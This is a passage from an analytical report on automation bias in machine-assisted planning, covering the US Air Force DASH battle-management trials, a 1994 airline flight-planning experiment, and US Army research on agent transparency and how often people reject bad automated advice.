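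The practical remedy for a language model is to link each claim it writes to a figure calculated by separate software. "Feasible" could be linked to a fuel calculation, and "low risk" to the number of minutes a route spends in range. Staff could then check the figures instead of relying on the adjectives. Park and colleagues' design allows this because a war game supplies the numbers behind the recommendation, whereas the 2024 COA-GPT had no fuel figure to link to.

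## The US Air Force trials of machine-made plans, 2025

The 2024 test of COA-GPT scored plans in a game, and no staff had to choose among them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in which serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station, worked with planning software. The trials are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the best-known result, from the last trial, 97 per cent of the top tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

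A battle manager's plan is smaller than a brigade's. It might send two strike aircraft, a jammer and a tanker against one target, and the battle manager has only minutes to make it. The results therefore apply only partly to an Army staff, which has hours for a war game and usually knows its own kind of operation well.

### How the trials ran

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each trial covered one of the 13. DASH-1, in April, was about deciding which actions are possible and permissible against an object such as an unidentified aircraft. DASH-2, in July, was about choosing a weapon for a known target, and DASH-3, in September, about building whole courses of action (COAs).

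Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force's public affairs office in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the procedure. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, which gave the organisers a baseline. Developers then wrote and revised new software with the battle managers' help. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* puts the writing time at two weeks. The battle managers then used the software in similar but not identical scenarios.

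Because the baseline always came first, some of the improvement could be due to practice. A trial in which half the crews started with the software would separate the effect of practice from that of the software. Crews are also hard to compare. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported that people who learned the job at different posts follow different processes for the same task.

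The Air Force unit that hosted the trials, the Shadow Operations Center at Nellis, also analysed the results, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance and workload. The public accounts of the trials are press releases and interviews, which omit who judged the plans, what rules they used, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. These details matter because the organisers had an interest in the result. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the centre, told DefenseScoop that the aim was to prove objectively that "the process was better", rather than to rank the vendors.

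### DASH-2: thousands of options, some of them wrong

Six companies, which the Air Force asked reporters not to name, and a team of the centre's own programmers took part in DASH-2. Their tools had to give a battle manager a ranked list of the weapons available against a target, often with reasons for the ranking. This is harder than choosing one weapon because a single task may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, as Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The scenario also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities.

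Henley reports the official results in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and listed 30 times as many options as crews working without them. In one hour, two vendors' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. About 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimates that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 per cent.

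Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, was more guarded, telling reporters in September that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported his example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle rather than blatant. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

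Finney also told DefenseScoop that some outputs in the trials were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. People consider the weather without prompting, but software can account for it only if given the data. Without weather data, every infrared option on the list has the same fault, as with the false fuel figure in the earlier example. To find the fault, an operator has to know that infrared sensors work badly through cloud, and then check the forecast.

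Claude's account is consistent with the claim of equal accuracy, because people in the trial made mistakes too. But he gave no error rate, and the Air Force hasn't published error rates for the individual tools.

The longer list can also prevent omission errors, in which a battle manager overlooks a useful option. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft such as the RC-135, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who designed the Air Force's model of decisions, expects a rich set of options to counterbalance such human biases. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he could welcome the satellite option and miss a mistake in it.

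### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

DASH-3 also had six companies and a team from the centre, but it brought in British operators as well as American and Canadian ones. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The operators had an hour to solve them.

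People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It contained the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including the probability that each would defeat a given target. The data were unclassified approximations because clearing new software for classified networks can take months.

Nellis Air Force Base published the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, on 5 January 2026. It quotes Colonel John Ohlund, director of the team behind the trials. He said the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. Of the best tool's courses of action, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

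Viability in DASH-3 essentially meant feasibility, as a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks explains, so ten viable plans could still be variations on one idea. A yes-or-no score also gives a plan that is one tanker short the same result as a hopeless one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Some of the failed human plans may have been equally close to viable.

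Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and the organisers watched for them. That is encouraging, but choosing an infrared weapon when there is cloud is a different kind of error, because the weapon exists, its data are correct and the plan reads sensibly. DASH-3 was also a weak test of whether the developers had fixed that kind of error, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers added weather by hand, for example by telling the operators that an airfield had closed. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Finney on weather as something for the crew to discuss and work around. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how well the best tool would do when the weather changes.

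### What the speed figures measure

The Air Force and reporters have published several figures for speed, and people easily mix them up.

| Trial | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Seven-fold shorter | Average decision time with and without the tools |
| DASH-2 | Sixteen-fold faster | Recommendations by machines and by people |
| DASH-2 | About 400 times faster | Plans produced per second |
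| DASH-3 | Up to 90% faster | Machine-made recommendations and traditional methods |

Breaking Defense calculated the figure of 400 itself. Claude said that the software generated ten courses of action (COAs) in roughly eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. That is 1.25 plans a second against one every 320 seconds, a ratio of 400. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of only 120. The ratio is higher because the software generated ten plans instead of three, and it counts plans that would not work.

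The DASH-3 figure of "up to 90 per cent faster" most likely means 90 per cent less time, or about two minutes instead of 19, which is a ten-fold gain. It can't be compared directly with the figure of 400, because the trials set different tasks and the figures measure different things. Even the DASH-2 figures are hard to reconcile with each other. A sixteen-fold gain on Claude's 16 minutes would give one minute, not eight seconds, so he and Ohlund were probably measuring different steps.

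Claude's eight seconds also exclude the time a person needs to read the result. If a battle manager spends one minute on each of the ten plans, the total is ten minutes and eight seconds, and the speed gain over 16 minutes falls from 120-fold to 1.6-fold. Checking only the top three brings the total to a little over three minutes, a five-fold gain. Human plans need checking too, but the planners at least know what they assumed.

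### How fair was the comparison?

Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats about DASH-3 in his interview with Breaking Defense. The 97 per cent figure is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for human performance in general. The Air Force hasn't published scores for the other tools or the best human crew.

When several tools are tested, the best score can overstate a tool's ability through luck alone. Suppose seven tools each produce viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool scores 29 or 30 out of 30 is about 76 per cent. With 300 plans from each, a score of 97 per cent would be very unlikely to result from luck. The number of plans used to calculate the DASH-3 figure is not public. A buyer can fairly argue that the best tool's score matters more than the average because the Air Force would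 buy the best tool, but this holds only if the same tool would win again on new problems.

The winning tool's developers had put all the data into a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. The comparison of under a minute with 19 minutes leaves out those hours of work. In a war, missile stocks and the commander's intent would keep changing, so someone would have to prepare the data again or write software that does it reliably.

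The organisers deliberately made the conditions hard for the human participants. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also added time pressure. People forgot or misremembered parts of the 20 pages, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said.

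Testing people this way can be justified, since a real conflict would also bring unfamiliar problems and too little time. If so, the result shows that good software can help users most when they know least about the problem, though they are then also least able to catch its mistakes. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, so an operator whose own plans work only half the time could still be a decent reviewer. DASH-3 produced no published evidence on whether such operators review plans well.

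Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours narrow uses for this reason. He wants tasks in which people still have a good intuition of what the result should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. People lacked that intuition for the stranger problems in DASH-3. Ohlund doesn't consider any of the tools ready for operational use.

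### Checking 300 options per problem

The 6,000 solutions for 20 problems in DASH-2 averaged 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of every 300 were invalid. At one minute per solution, a full review would take five hours per problem and 100 hours for all 20, for one hour's output from one vendor. The Air Force hasn't said whether the vendor with 70 per cent validity was one of the two that produced 6,000 solutions, so combining these figures is only an illustration.

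No battle manager would read all 300 options. The tools rank them, so a sensible operator starts at the top and stops after finding enough good ones. The table is based on the assumptions that an option's rank is unrelated to its validity, that errors are independent and that the operator judges every option correctly.

| Share of options that are valid | Bad options among 300 | Chance that the top option is bad | Average checks to find three good options |
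|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 30% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 30 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 97% | 9 | 3% | 3.1 |

On these assumptions the burden is light, even at 70 per cent. How well the operator checks matters more. If an operator never rejects a good option but misses half of the bad ones, about 18 per cent of the options they approve at 70 per cent validity will be bad. If the same operator catches eight in ten bad options instead, that falls to about 8 per cent. Another 290 options further down the list would not change either figure.

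Errors can share a cause. If the software ignores cloud, for example, its top ten options may all use the same infrared weapon. An operator who notices the problem can discard all ten together, but one who misses it once will probably miss it ten times. A separate program could remove every infrared option in seconds when the forecast shows cloud, so the staff could avoid the five-hour review for faults that somebody has anticipated. For other faults, they still depend on a person who knows the weapons.

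A long list also moves part of the decision to the software. Ohlund described to SIGNAL Media a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts and prioritises them before a person makes some final decisions. Finney insisted that a human will always make the final decision. But an operator with time to check only five of 300 options makes the final decision on only those five, which the software's ranking has selected.

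The danger grows if commanders carry out many of the options. After DASH-2, Ohlund looked forward to commanders executing several "kill chains" (the sequences from finding a target to striking it) at once. If each plan independently has a 97 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that 20 unchecked plans are all viable is 54 per cent.

Whether review improves results depends heavily on the true share of good plans. The opening section's formula for mission success illustrates this if viability stands in for success. With DASH-3's figures, the probability of good advice is 0.97 and the success rate of the staff's own plans is 0.48. Accepting every machine-made plan gives a success rate of 97 per cent, and perfect review raises it to 98.4 per cent. A reviewer who rejects every bad plan but also rejects more than about 3 per cent of the good ones does worse than no review.

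If 70 per cent of the machine's plans are good, perfect review raises the success rate from 70 to 84 per cent. A reviewer who catches every bad plan could also reject almost 40 per cent of the good ones before review became harmful. So a commander who believes that 97 per cent of the plans are good has a rational reason to check very little, but that habit leads to avoidable failures if bad weather or poor data lower the real share to 70 per cent. These figures assume that the staff still has 19 minutes to make its own plan.

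### Whether operators caught the bad plans

The trials seem to have come close to measuring reliance. A notice on BidNet Direct, a website for government tenders, lists the questions for a DASH trial on generating courses of action. The Air Force wanted to know how many decision opportunities the human-machine team missed, how fast it decided, how error-free its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in its solution.

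Readers could learn a good deal from the question about errors if the Air Force also published the software's own error rate. If 70 per cent of a tool's options were valid but 90 per cent of the options that operators chose were, either the operators or the tool's ranking must have filtered out bad ones. Comparing the operators' choices with the top-ranked options would show which. The published figures don't allow this, because the 97 per cent describes the options the machine generated, not those that people approved.

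DefenseScoop reported that the reasons behind the rankings in DASH-2 gave battle managers more confidence, and Nguyen said that working with the tools in DASH-3 increased her trust. These changes are welcome if the recommendations were good, but harmful if operators were equally confident in bad ones. Nobody has published a comparison of operators' confidence in good and bad recommendations.

Somebody caught bad plans in DASH-2, or Claude would not have known about the infrared weapon. According to War on the Rocks, experienced operators noticed hidden assumptions and physical limits. Claude's account does not specify whether operators spotted the errors in time or evaluators found them later. Human review would be shown to have worked only if operators spotted them in time.

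An earlier trial had at least checked whether the software missed options. In September 2024, eight companies and a military team spent a week on software for generating courses of action. Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that the evaluators looked at speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Colonel Christopher Cannon, then head of the team, said completeness meant whether the machine had considered all the available forces and weapons, because "we don't want the machine to ignore good options". This criterion tests the software for omissions. To test whether operators notice omissions, evaluators could remove a good option from the list and record how many operators noticed.

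Testing for commission errors would be just as simple. The organisers could insert a known number of flawed plans, some near the top of the ranking, and count how many of these the operators chose and how many sound plans they rejected.

The 2026 experiments have so far added more evidence on speed. In May, the Air Force linked three tools from different developers. One identified objects, another matched weapons to them, and the third generated COAs. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier, although the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes Air Force Research Laboratory software that scored runs with and without the vendors'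 tools in real time, giving crews and developers immediate feedback on the process. The article gives no figures for how often operators accepted a flawed option.

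## Airline pilots and dispatchers with a flight-planning computer

The Air Force has not published how often operators in its trials accepted a flawed plan, but an older civilian experiment measured this. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with a computer's help. In one of the four cases, the computer's route was poor. Four of the ten pilots who received that route without asking for it chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own.

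Rerouting an airliner has much in common with planning a mission. The planner has to balance safety, fuel, time and comfort while the situation keeps changing, and there are too many possible routes to list. Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe what a planner needs to know in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment. This includes how uncertain the weather forecasts are, but their computer had no measure of that uncertainty.

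### Three versions of the tool

The software, called the Flight Planning Testbed, ran on two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. The other showed fuel, arrival time and altitude for up to four routes. The researchers built three versions of the software.

In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes. The constraints version also let the pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. By default, that route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

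The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them all the same four cases in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. The researchers told those with the automatic version that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own.

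### Less searching and better fuel figures

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots decided to go round the northern end. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took the computer's route, which passed close to the forecast edge of the storm. Only two of the ten pilots with the sketching version took that route, and six stayed further north.

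Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single leg of the flight. Pilots who sketched their routes had to choose each leg separately, and at one navigation point they had to zoom in to see where they could go next. The enlarged map showed that the shorter leg ran close to the storm, and these pilots began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Of the 20 pilots with the other two versions, 18 looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine, and did not examine that choice closely.

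The computer's route was reasonable, so accepting it was not a mistake. But none of those 20 pilots worked out a southern route in detail, while four of the ten sketching pilots looked at both directions. This fits the definition of automation bias, since the advice replaced part of the pilots' own search. The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not noticed that the prediction applied to this case.

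In the second case, the suggestions helped. A flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass a storm on either side. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind display, and some pilots in the experiment did not know how to read the wind charts.

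The computer was also better at fine details. In the Portland case, two pilots who sketched their routes left the original route too late, which wasted fuel, while the search function found the best turning point. A tool can therefore prevent omission errors even as it leads people to examine fewer alternatives themselves.

### The route between two storms

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had taken off two minutes earlier, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. One possible route ran west of the main storms, through some forecast turbulence, and the other ran east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge.

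The computer suggested the eastern route because it did not account for possible errors in the forecast. The default settings required a route free of turbulence and precipitation, and the forecast map showed neither in the gap between the storms. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, which looked less safe, the computer proposed the less risky western route.

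Suppose, for illustration, that a bumpy flight on the western route carries a penalty of 1 and being caught between merging storms on the eastern route carries a penalty of 50. A program that treats the forecast as certain scores the western route at 1 and the eastern route at 0. But if the chance that the gap between the storms closes is *p*, the eastern route's expected penalty is 50*p*, which is worse than the western route's once *p* exceeds 2 per cent. The pilots could set limits on turbulence and precipitation in the tool, but they could not enter *p*.

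Engineers call this kind of failure brittleness. A brittle program works well in the situations its designers had in mind but gives bad answers when something outside its model matters. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) explain that a program can be brittle because its designers failed to foresee a situation, misjudged how the program would behave, made errors in building it, or deliberately simplified the model because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. In a more recent example, software in the Air Force's second trial proposed an infrared weapon for cloudy weather.

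The next table shows what the pilots did in the Cheyenne case.

| Out of ten pilots | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The second row is surprising because pilots with the automatic version explored more than anyone else and still chose the poor route most often.

### Why checking the alternatives did not help

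Several pilots with the automatic version reasoned similarly. After seeing the computer's suggested eastern route, they worked out a western one. They checked the turbulence forecast, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, and rejected it. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion. Layton and colleagues found no sign that these pilots considered how uncertain the weather around the eastern route was.

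Their turbulence check was bound to favour the computer's route, because the computer had chosen it for having no forecast turbulence. A pilot could expose the weakness only by asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong, as the sketching pilots did in the Portland case.

One pilot compared the suggested route with the original on fuel, time and turbulence before he had looked at the weather. After the test, he told the researchers that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the experiment, that all four pilots who took the eastern route with the automatic version later judged it a very poor choice.

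These pilots evidently knew enough about thunderstorms to see the problem. But by then the researchers had asked them to evaluate the full range of routes, including those they had not explored, and it is easier to criticise a plan when someone lays out the alternatives. So the debriefing does not show that the pilots would have spotted the flaw just by taking more time.

This complicates the idea of automation bias. The suggestion reduced the pilots' own search in the Portland case. In the Cheyenne case they did search, but they fell back on the suggested plan when they found a fault in an alternative. A supervisor who asked only whether the pilots had considered other options would have been satisfied with nine of the ten. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label because a designer cannot tell from it what to change.

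People can also make bad plans without a computer's help. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it leg by leg, turning away from the nearest storm each time until he was heading for the gap between the two worst ones. He never compared the whole route with a western one, and when the researchers asked him afterwards, he too preferred the western one. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the more reasonable western route required.

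### How far the numbers go

Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. Four of the ten pilots using that design chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten in the other group. If the design made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still occur about 30 per cent of the time.

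The evidence from the Portland case is much firmer, because the researchers calculated a probability below 0.4 per cent that chance alone would produce such a large difference in the routes chosen. So the experiment shows clearly that a suggestion changes which plan people pick. It is much less certain how often a bad suggestion leads to a bad decision, and the pilots' spoken reasoning is better evidence of that danger than the percentage.

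The fixed order of the cases may also have made the pilots less suspicious, because the computer had given good advice twice before they reached the flight from Cheyenne. People who regularly use a reliable tool have similar experience, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the suggestion. No pilots received the eastern route from a human dispatcher, so the experiment also cannot show that the effect depended on the suggestion coming from a computer.

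If the figures are right, though, whether the automatic version is worth having depends on how often the model fails. Suppose 99 reroutings in 100 resemble the Oakland case and one resembles the Cheyenne case. Compared with sketching, the automatic version saves eight minutes on four flights in ten, or about 5.3 hours over the 99 flights, and raises the chance of a poor choice on the remaining flight by 30 percentage points. That is about 18 hours saved for each extra aircraft sent between two growing storms, which few airlines would accept. If the model fails once in 10,000 reroutings, the saving is nearly 1,800 hours for each such flight. Designers rarely know this rate, because brittle cases are often the ones they failed to foresee.

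### Does it matter when the suggestion appears?

Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that a suggestion can have a significant effect when it comes early in a person's own evaluation of the problem. It influences how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The recorded sessions support this, but the experiment did not test timing very well. The sketching pilots never received a suggestion, so comparing them with the automatic group shows the effect of having a suggestion, not the effect of receiving it early.

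The closest thing to a test of timing is the comparison between pilots who asked for a route and pilots who received one unasked. In the published figures for the Cheyenne case, three pilots who asked for a route and four who received one unasked chose the poor route. On these figures, letting people request advice does not protect them much. In December 1991, Smith and McCoy had reported that none of the nine pilots tested with the constraints version, in which pilots asked for a route, made the poor choice. The final count included only one more pilot, so the researchers must have corrected or reclassified some of the choices before publication.

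One likely reason is that pilots asked the computer for a route early. In the sessions Layton and colleagues describe, pilots with the constraints version looked at the weather map and then let the computer find a route before drawing any of their own. Although they requested the route themselves, they still began with a finished plan. One of them did better in the Cheyenne case. After seeing the computer's eastern route, he went back to the weather, drew two western routes, compared them at length and chose one, accepting that he might have to change it as the storms developed.

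A better test would have people work on the problem before they saw any suggestion. In *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning tool, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report that the harm in the flight-planning research appeared smaller when people had first explored the problem themselves. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) applies a similar idea to modern cockpits. A recommendation that appears only in an emergency pushes pilots to reason backwards from the answer, so the proposed system helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight and makes no recommendations. Its designers think they might be able to add recommendations for emergencies later, since the pilots would already be engaged with the problem.

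### The repetition with airline dispatchers

Unlike pilots, dispatchers spend all day planning and following flights from the ground, so they are a closer match for a planning staff. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers to find out when the computer's suggestions influenced them, for better or worse, and how the suggestions changed their thinking.

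Smith, McCoy and Layton later drew on both pilots and dispatchers, 57 people in all, and reached the same conclusion as in the study of pilots. When the computer's model fails and it makes a poor recommendation, seeing that recommendation early can strongly influence a person to make a poor decision. The results suggest that the effect is not limited to pilots, but their summary does not give separate error rates for the two groups. The 40 per cent figure comes from the ten pilots with the automatic version and may not hold for dispatchers.

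Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions made by a route-planning tool called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are already planning a route, such as a slight change of course that would save seven minutes. Dispatchers can therefore compare the suggestion with their own plan, which may make it easier to reject. But many suggestions may have been impractical, so the figure does not show how well the dispatchers judged them. The airline was satisfied enough to license the software from January 2021.

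### What the researchers advised

According to Smith and McCoy, the common advice to keep a person "in the loop" to notice when brittle software fails is too vague to guide a design. Both designers and users make mistakes, so the right division of work depends on which mistakes are likely in a particular situation. The Cheyenne case supports their view, since every pilot was free to reject the computer's route, yet eight of the 30 chose it or drew the same one themselves.

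Layton and colleagues' main recommendation is to show the best plan of each kind instead of a single plan. For a storm, the computer would display the best route to the north beside the best route to the south, and the user would have to look at the weather to choose between them. If the Cheyenne pilots had seen both routes at the start, neither would have been the obvious plan to fall back on. The researchers also warn that people may fix on the displayed plans and miss a better one.

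They also suggest that the computer should warn the user when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not display the route. A minimum distance from any severe storm is a simple rule that could work even without a good model of uncertainty. It would have removed the eastern route, but it would not protect against a danger that no rule covered.

The researchers also recommend making the difference between the current and forecast weather maps impossible to miss, because some pilots planned the first part of the flight with the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without realising which was on the screen. They propose a display that dims every stretch of airway with more turbulence than the user will accept, which would help people find routes without generating one for them. They also suggest a second review by someone in a different job, with the crew checking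 the dispatcher's plan or the dispatcher checking the crew's.

The fourth case gave the researchers a reason to keep the sketching function in any version. An isolated storm near Dallas lay on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans and was moving slowly north-east. The northern route was three minutes shorter and used about 2 per cent less fuel, but a third of the pilots chose the southern one, mostly to be safer. The researchers saw no objective way to say who was right. A tool that offered only the route it rated best would have imposed one answer where experienced pilots disagree, much as a planning tool with preset weights imposes one on a commander.

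The 1994 experiment tested none of these remedies. The group later studied critiquing, in which the person makes a plan or diagnosis first and the computer comments on it. Smith's *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists an empirical evaluation of the method that he published with Stephanie Guerlain and others in 1999. At the time, the same team was working on software for identifying antibodies in blood. Laboratory diagnosis usually has a correct answer that a program can check, which is seldom true of a plan for a flight or a battle.

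### From storms to an enemy

In their evaluation of Weasel, a tool that helps intelligence analysts work out what the enemy might do, Hayes and colleagues set out to ask whether the findings would carry over to soldiers. They also set out to ask whether experts and less experienced planners differ, and whether it helps to show the computer's plans only after people have written some of their own.

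Unlike the flight planner, Weasel shows its assumptions. An analyst states whether the enemy is attacking or defending, which units it has, and which rules it will probably follow, such as putting defenders on every avenue of approach. The program then lists the arrangements of enemy units that fit, and the list changes if the analyst switches a rule off. This partly addresses the problem in the Cheyenne case, where nothing on the screen prompted pilots to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Hayes and colleagues had watched expert analysts overlook relevant enemy plans, sometimes because they held on to an assumption after the situation had changed.

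Weasel can still be brittle. It looks for the enemy's most likely plans and doesn't help with the most dangerous ones. Another program, Fox, then uses Weasel's list to generate friendly courses of action that do well against the enemy plans on it. If the analyst assumes that the enemy will defend every road, but the enemy deliberately leaves one undefended, the real enemy plan will be missing from the list and Fox will not test any friendly plan against it.

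The experiment with pilots probably overstates the problem for a military staff in some ways. Each pilot worked alone with software he had known for less than two hours, whereas a staff has several people who can object. It understates the problem in other ways. The flight planner gave no written reasons for its route, so pilots could not be swayed by a well-written argument. The storms also did not react to the aircraft, whereas an enemy who learned that a route planner favours gaps between known positions could leave a gap on purpose and wait there.

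## US Army experiments on how much a planning agent should explain

The pilots on the flight from Cheyenne saw a route with no reasons and no warning that the forecast might be wrong. A tool that explained its plans might prevent such mistakes. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, which later developed COA-GPT, spent several years testing how much a planning tool should explain. Their software advised one person in charge of several unmanned vehicles or a small convoy, and they deliberately made some of its advice wrong.

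In one experiment, people rejected 55 per cent of the bad plans when they saw only the plan, and 81 per cent when they also saw its reasons and uncertainties. Later experiments by Australian researchers mostly confirmed that explanations help people accept good advice, but found little or no improvement in rejecting bad advice. In another Army experiment, people wrongly accepted advice less often when it came with a short explanation, but adding the age of the underlying report cancelled most of the benefit.

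### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model that guided much of this work. In this research, an agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Its transparency is how much of its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty the interface shows. The model adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. The examples in the table are invented.

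| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | "Send the boat to search the northern sector" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The boat is slower than the helicopter but can search for longer" |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "The search should take 40 minutes, but fog could slow the boat" |

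In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs to support all three levels, since someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Nobody had tested this idea by the time of Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

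The model is meant to produce calibrated reliance, not to win the user's trust. Chen and colleagues write that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a person who learns that a tool is unreliable should trust it less. They also distinguish reliance from compliance. An officer who consults only the tool and ignores the intelligence reports relies on it heavily, even if he rejects most of its plans. If he reads everything and then adopts the tool's plan, he relies on it less but complies with it. Automation bias is closer to heavy reliance than to compliance, but the experiments mostly measured compliance because it is much easier to record.

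Chen and colleagues also list an outcome missing from the usual table of right and wrong acceptances, in which a person rejects a bad plan and replaces it with another bad one. The experiments with two plans ruled this out because anyone who rejected the worse plan automatically got the better one, but a staff that rejects a plan still has to find one that works.

### Choosing between plan A and plan B

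In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Before each mission they watched the vehicles and received four messages, such as patrol reports or news from the commander, two of which mattered to the task. The agent then recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Participants compared the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, and chose one.

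Each participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays. One display showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges varied in size and colour with the importance of each factor. The fullest display also marked uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and a line of text stating, for example, that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

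In three of the eight missions on each display, plan B was better because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. To catch the error, participants had to connect that information with the plan. Planning officers often have to do the same when a tool lacks a fact they know.

The two middle columns of the next table come from Bhaskara's review, and the last two are derived from them and the five-to-three ratio of good to bad recommendations.

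| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Plan A accepted overall | Better plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Participants accepted plan A about as often with every display, but they chose the better plan far more often with the fullest one. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown this improvement. Someone who accepted plan A every time without reading it would have been right in 62.5 per cent of the missions, and participants who saw only the plan did only about six percentage points better.

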